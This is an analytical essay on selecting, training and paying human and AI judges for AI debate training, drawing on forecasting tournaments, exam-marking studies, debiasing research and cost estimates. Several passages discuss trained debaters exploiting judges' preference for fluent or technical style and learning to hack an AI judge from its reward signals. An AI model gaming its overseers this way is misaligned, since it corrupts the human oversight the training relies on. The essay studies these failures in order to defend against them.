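The Good Judgment Project tested both training and selection on a large scale. It was one of five university teams in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

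The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning, and some to work in online teams. The course taught people to consider how often similar events happen, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers called the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, superforecasters and put them in five elite teams.

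They scored accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The table shows average second-year scores for forecasts made in the first, middle and last weeks that a question was open.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
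|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 8%, teamwork alone by 18%, and both together by 28%, so the effects roughly added up. But trained teams did no better than untrained ones in the first and last weeks, and Mellers and colleagues found a significant overlap between the two effects in the second year as a whole. In the first year, the effects came close to adding up in all three periods.

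The superforecasters' scores in the middle two weeks were about a third lower than those of the trained teams. Selection probably explains only part of this. The superforecasters also had unusually good teammates and a flattering title, and they made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bias, Information, Noise* that the superforecasters had no control group. Separating talent from working conditions would have required leaving some top performers in ordinary teams.

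The project also chose them for past accuracy rather than credentials, so their success supports selection by track record more than selection by expertise. A short track record can be useful. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had answered an average of about 15 of those questions. The best group stayed ahead for the rest of the two years. Debate researchers could likewise test judges on a few dozen debates with known answers, but they would still need to know whether skill on those debates carried over to harder ones.

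### How much did knowledge help?

Political knowledge predicted forecasting accuracy. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who had forecast in both years. Accuracy correlated at 0.30 with working in a team, 0.22 with political knowledge, 0.22 with intelligence and 0.17 with training.

These correlations understate the benefit of training relative to that of knowledge, because forecasters were either trained or not, while their knowledge varied by degrees. If about half of the forecasters took the 45-minute course, a correlation of 0.17 means that those who took it were roughly 0.35 standard deviations more accurate than the others. To gain as much accuracy from general political knowledge, a forecaster of average knowledge would have to learn enough to surpass about 94% of participants.

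Specialist knowledge might have helped more than the general knowledge of current affairs that the tests measured. The tests were short and the participants were already well informed, which makes differences in knowledge harder to detect. IARPA also chose subjects as different as Greek debt and North Korean nuclear tests, so nobody could be a specialist in most of them. A debate judge chosen to match the subject would have a larger advantage.

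The same analysis doesn't show whether knowledge can replace training, because its regression had no term for whether training helped knowledgeable forecasters less. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy, training and teamwork about 12%, and all five about 20%. The last figure is close to the sum of the first two, but random assignment nearly guarantees that. The researchers assigned training without regard to knowledge, so the two were almost uncorrelated and each explained a separate share of the variation.

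One result does suggest that selecting judges and training them can partly substitute for each other. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have partly made up for lower ability, though the later questions may also have rewarded different skills.

### Doubts about what the training did

*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the tournament with a model that estimates each forecaster's underlying ability. It found that controlling for extraneous variables reduced or eliminated the benefits of training and teamwork, and in some cases reversed them. It also found that a tendency to respond strategically helped distinguish superforecasters from others, which makes it harder to say what their skill was.

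Mellers and colleagues had controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it, and the benefits remained. The two analyses therefore disagree even though both used controls. Controlling for something that training improved, such as the habit of revising a forecast, can hide a real benefit. Still, the conflict makes the exact sizes of these effects doubtful, and the case for training shouldn't rest on this tournament alone.

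Even if the benefits are real, they may not be the ones a debate judge needs. Satopää and colleagues divided forecasters' errors into bias, missing information and noise. Bias here means consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance that the status quo will change, and noise means variation unrelated to what happens. With training, their estimate of bias for people working alone fell only from 0.46 to 0.45. They found that reducing noise was the main way all three interventions improved accuracy, including the course intended to correct biases. INSEAD Knowledge's *The secret ingredients of superforecasting* attributes about half of the gains in accuracy to noise reduction.

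"Noise" in this model includes any response to an irrelevant signal. If fluency were unrelated to truth, a judge who always preferred the more fluent debater would look noisy, even though a debater could exploit that preference every time. The course might have reduced that kind of response or only random wavering, and the model can't distinguish them. Reducing only random wavering would help debate training less, because consistent errors do more harm there than random ones.

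### Experienced teachers and trained graduates

Exam boards also have to decide whether to select experts or train other people. In Britain they have usually hired teachers of the subject, largely out of custom, according to *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010).

In *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird tested this custom with 57 people who had English degrees. Seventeen had never taught, 16 had recently trained as teachers, 15 had taught for at least three years, and 9 had both taught and marked the test before. Everyone attended the usual two days of training and then marked the same 98 English tests taken by 14-year-olds. The researchers treated the chief marker's marks as correct.

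The graduates who had never taught ranked the pupils almost as reliably as the experienced markers. Their total marks correlated on average at 0.89 with the chief marker's, compared with 0.92 for the experienced group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave a pupil the same overall level as the chief marker, or in the average size of their disagreements with him.

Experience mattered on two tasks about Shakespeare. On the reading task, the average correlation was 0.78 for the graduates and 0.86 for the experienced markers. Individual graduates ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, and experienced markers from 0.82 to 0.89. The best graduate did as well as any experienced marker, so experience was mainly useful for avoiding bad markers, which an exam board could also do by testing applicants.

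All of these markers knew the subject, so the experiment compares those with and without teaching experience and doesn't test the effect of subject knowledge. Everyone also received training, so the experiment can't show how much worse the graduates would have done without it.

Meadows and Billington compared how 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates from other disciplines marked parts of GCSE English exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. The groups were equally accurate overall. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates, but some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. QCA, the agency then responsible for England's national tests, reported in *Research into marking quality* (2009) that an earlier study by the same researchers had found no justifiable reason to consider examiners' backgrounds when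 recruiting them. QCA nevertheless continued to give priority to qualified teachers with relevant experience.

These results are encouraging for training, but markers have a mark scheme, which debate judges lack. Experts write the scheme, which describes what a good answer contains, so markers can use some of the experts' knowledge without having it themselves. Nobody can write such a scheme for a question whose answer is unknown. Experts could still give debate judges a list of common errors in a field, although a debater trained to win would have an incentive to use errors that weren't on it.

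These studies also measure accuracy by agreement with the chief marker. If he rewards elegant handwriting or long essays, a marker who does the same will look more accurate. The studies therefore show that trained people can learn to agree with an expert, but they provide little evidence about whether either group resists being swayed by presentation.

### What debiasing training has achieved

Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested training aimed directly at biases in two experiments published in 2015. Participants either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched an instructional video. Together, the experiments covered six biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The games reduced bias by roughly a third immediately afterward and by about a quarter at least two months later.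 The videos reduced it by about a fifth at both points.

These effects are substantial for a single session, and practice with feedback seems to have worked better than explanation alone. But the participants took tests designed to reveal the biases they had just learned about, while a judge has to notice a bias without being told to look for it.

Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this problem in 2019 by having 290 graduate business students play one of the games either before or after working on an apparently unrelated case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the tempting choice was to go ahead on incomplete evidence. Students who had already played the game were less likely to make that choice, and their written explanations suggest that they had looked less selectively for confirming evidence.

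The students' course schedules determined who played first, so this was not a fully randomised trial. It is still much better evidence than another bias quiz would provide, because the lesson carried over to a different task without a reminder. Such evidence is rare. A 2021 review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found 11 suitable studies of whether the effects of debiasing last, but only one of whether they transfer to a different context.

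None of the six biases was a preference for fluent, technical or confident language. The games show that people can learn to correct some predictable errors, but researchers would have to test whether a similar game could teach judges to discount presentation.

### Does training still work on experts?

Training may help experts less than novices. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking* describes research in which meetings to agree on how to apply a mark scheme did little to improve experienced examiners' reliability. The published version suggests that the need for such standardisation might decrease with experience. The extended toy model predicts the same pattern because experts have less left to correct.

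Training may also correct some errors but not others. *Tools for the trade*, a review of what makes marking reliable, cites research in which training made individual examiners more consistent, and a separate study in which retraining didn't change how lenient or severe examiners were. Leniency is fairly harmless in a debate if the judge treats both sides equally, but a lasting preference for long answers would be harmful. Marking research gives little indication of whether retraining would remove that preference.

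Experts still have errors to correct. Mellers and colleagues' 2015 paper cites an experiment by Reyna and others in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing than college students. Framing means describing the same outcomes in different ways, for example as lives saved or lives lost, so almost nothing changes except the presentation. Years of professional judgment had apparently not taught the analysts to discount the framing, possibly because they seldom received clear feedback.

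Teaching experts about such problems has had mixed results. The physicians in Qazi's trial did worse with flawed advice despite their AI training, and encouraging philosophers to reflect did not reduce order effects. General instruction may fail because experts already know what they should do but don't do it when making a judgment.

A nudge is meant to work at the moment of choice by changing how people encounter it, without lengthy teaching. The 2026 trial of nudges against automation bias tests a two-part nudge with 72 physicians who already have AI training. The trial is a useful test of the substitution argument because its participants have both medical expertise and training. A benefit would suggest that they had been neglecting knowledge they already had. If the nudge didn't help, it might have been too weak, or the physicians might have lacked the knowledge to reject the AI's advice.

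A comparable prompt for debate judges could ask them, before they give a verdict, to write down the claim that decides the dispute and how they checked it. This would aim to raise *c*, the share of claims checked, which an expert can do more easily than a novice.

### What training can't supply

The best reason to select experts is that training judges to distrust rhetoric doesn't teach them which answer is right. In the detective debates, people who correctly spotted the manipulated side were no more accurate than those who didn't.

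Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which two specialists in theoretical computer science argued about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. Roughly, P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly with the help of random choices. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and so picked the lying debater. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding and never corrected it. Training the judge to discount confidence or technical language would not have helped, but a computer scientist would probably have understood the question.

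To address this, the researchers let judges ask questions throughout the debate. In the next debate, on a different question, every judge identified the honest debater. One success proves little, but it suggests that the rules of a debate can supply some of the knowledge judges lack if the honest side knows what they have misunderstood.

Training may also protect judges only against the cues it names. Suppose a course teaches judges to discount length and jargon. Debaters trained against those judges will get less reward for both, and may turn to invented precision or appeals to authority. If a second course covered those cues, debaters could switch again. Knowledge of the subject is a more general defence, because it doesn't depend on which cue the debater uses.

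Training can also make a judge discount rhetoric too much. A judge who treats technical language as a sign of deceit will penalise honest debaters on questions that can't be answered accurately without it. In the toy model, this would mean training had pushed *b* below zero, and a dishonest debater could gain by sounding plain and modest. Researchers can guard against this by including practice debates in which the more polished side is right.

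The worry that training fades seems less serious. The forecasting course appeared to help throughout tournaments lasting eight to ten months, although participants could reread the material. The games still had much of their effect after two or three months. Developers could also repeat a course of an hour or less far more easily than they could give someone a medical education.

### Finding good judges without relying on credentials

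In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell treat selecting and training judges as parts of the same project. They suggest filtering judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or recognised experts. They also list ways to improve the judges who remain, such as practice, peer review, debiasing and argument mapping (diagramming how the claims in an argument support one another).

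A filter that keeps only judges who agree with the experts will also keep any preference for style that the experts share. Irving and Askell hope to find filters that work without a known right answer, but note that researchers need known answers to test whether a filter works. Practice debates with known answers are a safer test than a panel's opinion, particularly if the wrong side is sometimes more polished.

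Selection of this kind differs from hiring by degree or job title because the superforecasters and the best undergraduate markers had shown that they could do the task. To choose debate judges, researchers could first require enough subject knowledge to follow the dispute, then select the people who judge best when the debaters' presentation varies, and train them on the mistakes they still make.

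How much each step matters should depend on the question. Royal-Dawson and Baird propose a scheme for marking exams that adapts fairly well to other kinds of judging. They would let non-specialists or machines mark questions for which experts can list everything an acceptable answer might contain. They would use people who know the subject when the criteria are necessarily vague, and reserve teachers for questions closely tied to what happens in the classroom.

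In debates, trained non-experts may be enough when the dispute comes down to something they can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in a document or a program produces a certain output. Experts are hard to replace when the judge has to recognise a missing assumption or decide whether a technical objection matters. Those disputes also tend to take the longest to check, so experts are likely to leave some claims unchecked and would still benefit from training to discount rhetoric.

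Credentials are less useful for choosing judges when the questions are ones where experts rarely learn whether they were right, such as long-range political forecasts, and a record of good judgment is more useful.

It may be hard to tell in advance which kind of question a debate involves. Meadows and Billington found that some exam questions were harder for certain groups to mark reliably, but that surface features, such as the number of marks available, didn't predict which ones. Debate researchers would probably have to test both experts and trained non-experts on a sample of each type of question and see where the non-experts do worse.

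## What do expert judges cost in debate training, and where are they worth it?

Experts in mathematics and science cost roughly five times as much per hour as lay judges, and some lawyers cost more than twenty times as much. For a small training run, finding experts is probably harder than paying them. Experts are worth the most on questions where lay judges tend to make the same mistake, because adding more lay judges then makes the verdict worse.

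### The price of 9,600 verdicts

In Wang's experiments, a small model wrote eight answers to each of eight problems at every training step, and an AI judge scored all 64. Over 150 steps, that makes 9,600 verdicts. Larger models would probably need many more.

Liu and colleagues paid lay judges $18 an hour and expected their task to take 15 minutes. If people gave those 9,600 verdicts at that pace, the work would take 2,400 hours. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's summary of advertised pay, listed a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science work open to US residents. The other expert rates below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

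| Judges | Hourly pay | Cost of 2,400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | $18 | $43,200 |
| Mathematics and science experts (median) | $90 | $216,000 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | up to $288,000 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | $408,000 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | up to $960,000 |

Developers who hire through a recruiter pay more than these wages. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, pays 60–70% of its gross revenue to contractors, according to the investor-research site Sacra. At that rate, a mathematician who earns $90 an hour costs the developer $129–$150 an hour, and the whole run costs $309,000–$360,000.

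Advertised pay varies widely within a profession, so a job title is a poor guide to what a developer is buying. AITraining.jobs lists medians from $37 on one platform to $180 on another for medicine and nursing, and from $20 to $141 for law. Some of the difference comes from hiring in different countries, and some probably comes from differences in skill.

The time per verdict matters as much as the hourly rate. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of less than two minutes per comparison. At two minutes each and $90 an hour, 9,600 verdicts would cost $28,800, which is less than lay judges would cost at 15 minutes each. But those lawyers strongly favoured longer documents, so fast expert verdicts may be poor value. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions,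 which took about two hours each. At that rate and speed, the run would cost $1.92 million, though judging a debate should be quicker than writing an answer from scratch.

### Finding enough people

For a large AI company, $216,000 is a small sum. Mercor claims on its website that it pays experts about $2 million a day (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Mercor also says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, but its openings ranged from soccer commentary to investment banking, so the total is little help in estimating how many people could judge a dispute in one branch of physics.

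If 300 people were qualified and willing, each would have to work only eight hours. If there were 20, each would have to give 480 verdicts over 120 hours, or three full working weeks.

The experts would also have to be available at the right moments. In a run like Wang's, the next training step can't start until all 64 verdicts are in. Twenty experts working at once would need an hour to judge 64 answers, since some would have to judge four. The 150 steps would then take 150 hours, even if nobody was late. In a run a hundred times as long, the wait would probably be a bigger problem for the company than the expense. That run would cost $21.6 million at $90 an hour and take 15,000 hours, or a little over seven years of 40-hour weeks.

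### What else the money would buy

A developer could buy several lay verdicts instead of one expert verdict and go with the majority. The table shows how often the majority would be right if each lay judge were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent. In the last column, rhetoric for the wrong side has lowered each judge's accuracy to 45%. I rounded the number of judges down to an odd number to avoid ties.

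| Expert's hourly cost | Lay judges for the same money | Majority right at 60% each | Majority right at 45% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | 5 | 68% | 41% |
| $150 (the $90 expert at the higher recruiter's price) | 7 | 71% | 39% |
| $170 | 9 | 73% | 38% |
| $400 | 21 | 83% | 32% |

Lay judges compete well with experts when their mistakes are independent and nobody is misleading them. A $400 attorney would then have to be right more than 83% of the time to be the better buy. But once rhetoric makes each lay judge wrong more often than right, their majority vote is less accurate than a coin toss, and adding judges lowers its accuracy further.

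Voting also magnifies the effect of rhetoric. If rhetoric lowers each lay judge's accuracy from 60% to 45%, each judge's log-odds of being right fall by about 0.6, but those of a majority of seven fall by about 1.3, and the panel's accuracy drops from 71% to 39%. An expert who also starts at 71% and is as easily swayed as each lay judge would drop only to 57%. The expert would therefore be the better choice even without any special resistance to rhetoric.

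The fall to 45% is a fairly pessimistic assumption. Liu and colleagues measured an average effect of 0.37 in log-odds, which would take a lay judge from 60% to about 51% and a panel of seven from 71% to 52%. The panel would then be nearly useless but not harmful. However, a debater trained against the panel might well find stronger rhetoric than the study used.

Panels may be a poor use of lay judges in training. If their errors are random, a developer could have seven people each judge a different answer, instead of all judging the same one, and let the errors cancel out over the training run. Neither approach removes a mistake that most judges share.

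An expert would be worth paying for on a question like the one about the ice cube with the air bubble. Many people without training in physics may wrongly accept the argument that the water level falls when the bubble disappears, because it seems natural. Developers can't detect such a shared error from votes alone, but they could give lay judges practice debates with known answers and look for questions where the panel does worse than its individual members, since more votes won't help there.

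### Training a model on expert verdicts

A developer who can't get 9,600 expert verdicts could collect a few hundred and build an AI judge that imitates them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI did this for AI-written answers about the news. Its researchers interviewed senior practitioners about particular AI outputs, asking which cues they had relied on and what would have changed their judgment. The researchers turned the answers into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label examples, a senior expert settled their disagreements, and the researchers adjusted an AI judge to match the labels.

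One task was to sort the sources cited in an answer into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag outlets under state control. On about 150 new citations, two experts' agreement was 0.83 for source type and 0.69 for state control, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI judge's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81 for source type and 0.97 for state control. On whether answers were politically neutral, the experts' agreement was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

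The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to write their own rules for judging sources without expert guidance. The agents' agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the expert-guided judge. This comparison is biased towards the expert-guided judge, because the researchers defined a bad source partly by the categories they had built into that judge. Its ratings of the sourcing of whole answers correlated with the experts' at only 0.37, though this was still higher than the agents' correlations.

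The saving could be large. Two experts labelled about 380 citations each, about 760 in total. If 760 debate verdicts were enough to build a judge, they would take 190 hours and cost $17,100 at $90 an hour, not including the cost of the interviews. But deciding who won a debate is harder than deciding whether a source is a newspaper, so building the judge might take many more verdicts.

Such a judge can easily inherit the experts' weakness for style. Goldfarb and colleagues measure success by agreement with experts, so if the experts favour long answers, a judge that does the same will score better. Writing the standards down may remove some of this bias, since few experts would tell an interviewer that long answers impress them. Adjusting the judge to match the experts' labels could then restore it. Narrow questions, such as whether an outlet is under state control, leave less room for this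 bias than a verdict on a whole debate.

Debaters train against the AI judge, which will also have weaknesses that the experts don't. Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that AI companies can't optimise for them. Secrecy gives much less protection in debate training, because debaters receive the judge's verdicts as rewards and can learn to hack the judge from thousands of them.

### Sending experts the disputed cases

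Another way to save expert time is to let cheap judges handle the cases they agree on. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested a related idea on transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months refining a codebook, a written guide to labelling what tutors do. The researchers took its earliest version, had six AI models apply it to 6,595 utterances, and selected cases where the models disagreed strongly. Experts labelled some of these cases and explained why, and an AI model used their explanations to revise the codebook.

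AI models that followed the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the original, which had taken six months. The experts spent only a few additional hours on the revision, but they already knew the task, so the method may have drawn on what they had learned earlier. When experts answered general questions about the disagreements instead of labelling cases, the best result was 60.5%. Two automatic methods that used no expert input made the codebook worse.

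He and colleagues measured disagreement with the entropy of the models' votes. If *p_c* is the share of *n* models that choose label *c*, the score is:

disagreement = −Σ *p_c* log₂ *p_c* / log₂ *n*

The disagreement score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different labels. A debate has only two possible winners, so the highest score six model judges can produce is 0.39, for a 3–3 split. A 5–1 split scores 0.25. A developer could send every debate that scores above some threshold to an expert.

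A unanimous verdict scores 0 even when it is wrong because, as He and colleagues point out, their measure tracks disagreement rather than error. Experts are most useful where cheap judges share a mistake, but this method sends them to cases where those judges disagree.

Training could make the problem worse. In Wang's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's answers to new problems to accepting 91%, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Two independent judges would disagree on 49% of answers if each accepted 57%, but on only 16% if each accepted 91%. An expert who saw only disputed cases would therefore be called in less often as the judges became less reliable.

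Style is also more likely to sway the expert in disputed cases. If the cheap judges split because the evidence is finely balanced, the expert may find it finely balanced too, and a small effect of presentation is most likely to change a close verdict. Asking for a written reason, as He and colleagues did, may encourage the expert to check the evidence, but people often leave out what actually swayed them.

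### Auditing a random sample

Experts could also check a random sample of the cheap judge's verdicts, including the unanimous ones. Auditing 5% of a 9,600-verdict run, or 480 verdicts, would take 120 hours and cost $10,800 at $90 an hour. Even at an hour per verdict, the audit would cost $43,200, no more than hiring lay judges for the whole run.

If the experts overturn 10% of the 480 sampled verdicts, the true error rate is probably within about 3 percentage points of that. The audit is also likely to turn up new tricks. If a debater uses a successful trick in 1% of debates throughout the run, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those debates is 1 − 0.99^480, or about 99%. In any 30-step stretch, the experts would see only 96 debates, and the chance falls to 62%. Developers who want to stop a run early would therefore need to audit a larger share of debates, particularly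 once the judge starts accepting more answers.

Experts should give their own verdict before seeing the cheap judge's. Otherwise they may just follow it, as many radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

An audit doesn't pass the experts' taste for style directly to the debaters, because the experts' verdicts don't set the reward. But if the same rhetoric fools both the cheap judge and the expert, they will agree and the audit will miss the error. If the developers keep adjusting the cheap judge until the experts stop objecting, the judge will also come to share the experts' preferences. Including some debates with known answers would expose errors that the experts share with the judge.

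### Asking the judge to check one step

The most ambitious way to save expert time is to change the debate so that the judge has to read very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read, from the question and transcript together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The debate itself can be any length.

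Their method is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. If the calculation has *s* elementary steps, each combining two earlier values, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which step Bob chose and three more to read its result and its two inputs:

Debate Query Complexity ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

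A calculation with a million steps therefore needs about 23 bits. This is less work for a person than it sounds, because they can read "step 412,007" at a glance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently decide, a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and "/poly" allows it some fixed extra advice for each length of input. By the theorem, these are exactly the problems for which the number of bits the judge reads grows no faster than a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. In the proof, Alice writes out the work that an ordinary judge would have done after the debate, so that Bob can point to a mistake in that too.

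By one estimate, a judge needs to check around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. This is about the minimum when every bit of the input can affect the answer, and letting the judge choose where to check at random reduces it by at most three bits. Harder problems can require more, but if the full check would take a trillion steps, the formula still allows only up to 43 bits.

Wang's best AI judge accepted a solution whose only mistake was in the final sum. A debate opponent could help in such a case by pointing to that sum. The judge would then only have to add three numbers, however fluent the rest of the solution was, and wouldn't need to be an expert to settle disputes like this.

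Other disputes depend on a step that only a specialist can assess, such as whether a drug slows the pulse enough for doctors to guess who is taking it. If an expert paid $90 an hour could check such a step in three minutes, each verdict would cost $4.50, the same as 15 minutes of a lay judge's time.

In theory, style can't sway an expert who checks a single bit, but a step in a medical argument is a sentence, which a debater can word persuasively. The debaters also choose which step the judge checks. If experts misjudge one correct step in a thousand, and those steps occur at random, a sound argument with 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a dishonest debater who knows the experts' habits can point straight to it. Checking a single step saves a great deal of time, but it makes the verdict depend on the expert's judgment where it may be weakest.

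The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so few checks, and what happens when the debaters have limited abilities. Those limits matter because an honest debater who can't find the flaw in a long argument can't show it to the judge.

### The hidden costs of a small pool

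All of these methods rely on a small number of specialists, so fatigue is a concern as well as pay. Someone who has to judge 480 debates will probably get tired of it, and a tired judge may rely more on cues such as length. The last hundred verdicts may therefore reward style more than the first hundred did. Developers could check for this by repeating a few early debates near the end with one side's wording changed. Shorter shifts would also help, but they would slow the run down further.

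Specialists in a narrow field have often learned from the same textbooks or from each other. If their errors are correlated, extra experts add less than they seem to. A standard approximation treats *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, seven experts count as about 2.5 independent judges. If most of them have learned the same mistake, a majority vote will reinforce it, just as it does among laypeople. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified people might have given their AI judge different targets.

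Small fields also make conflicts of interest hard to avoid. An expert may have to judge a debate about a colleague's theory, or about a treatment they earn their living from. Experts may also hope for more work from the AI company that hired them, and so avoid verdicts that would embarrass it. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and they try to build panels with varied professional and political views. Such panels are easier to build in journalism than in a specialism with 20 available people. Goldfarb and colleagues also have an interest in this argument, since Forum AI builds the kind of independent evaluation they recommend.

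Some experts may resent the work. Katie Williams, a Mercor contractor quoted by Angelo, joked about "training AI to take my job someday". Resentment of AI in general would do little harm in a debate because both sides are AI systems. It could matter if the debate were about whether AI can safely replace people in the expert's own profession, because the best-qualified judges would then have a stake in the answer.
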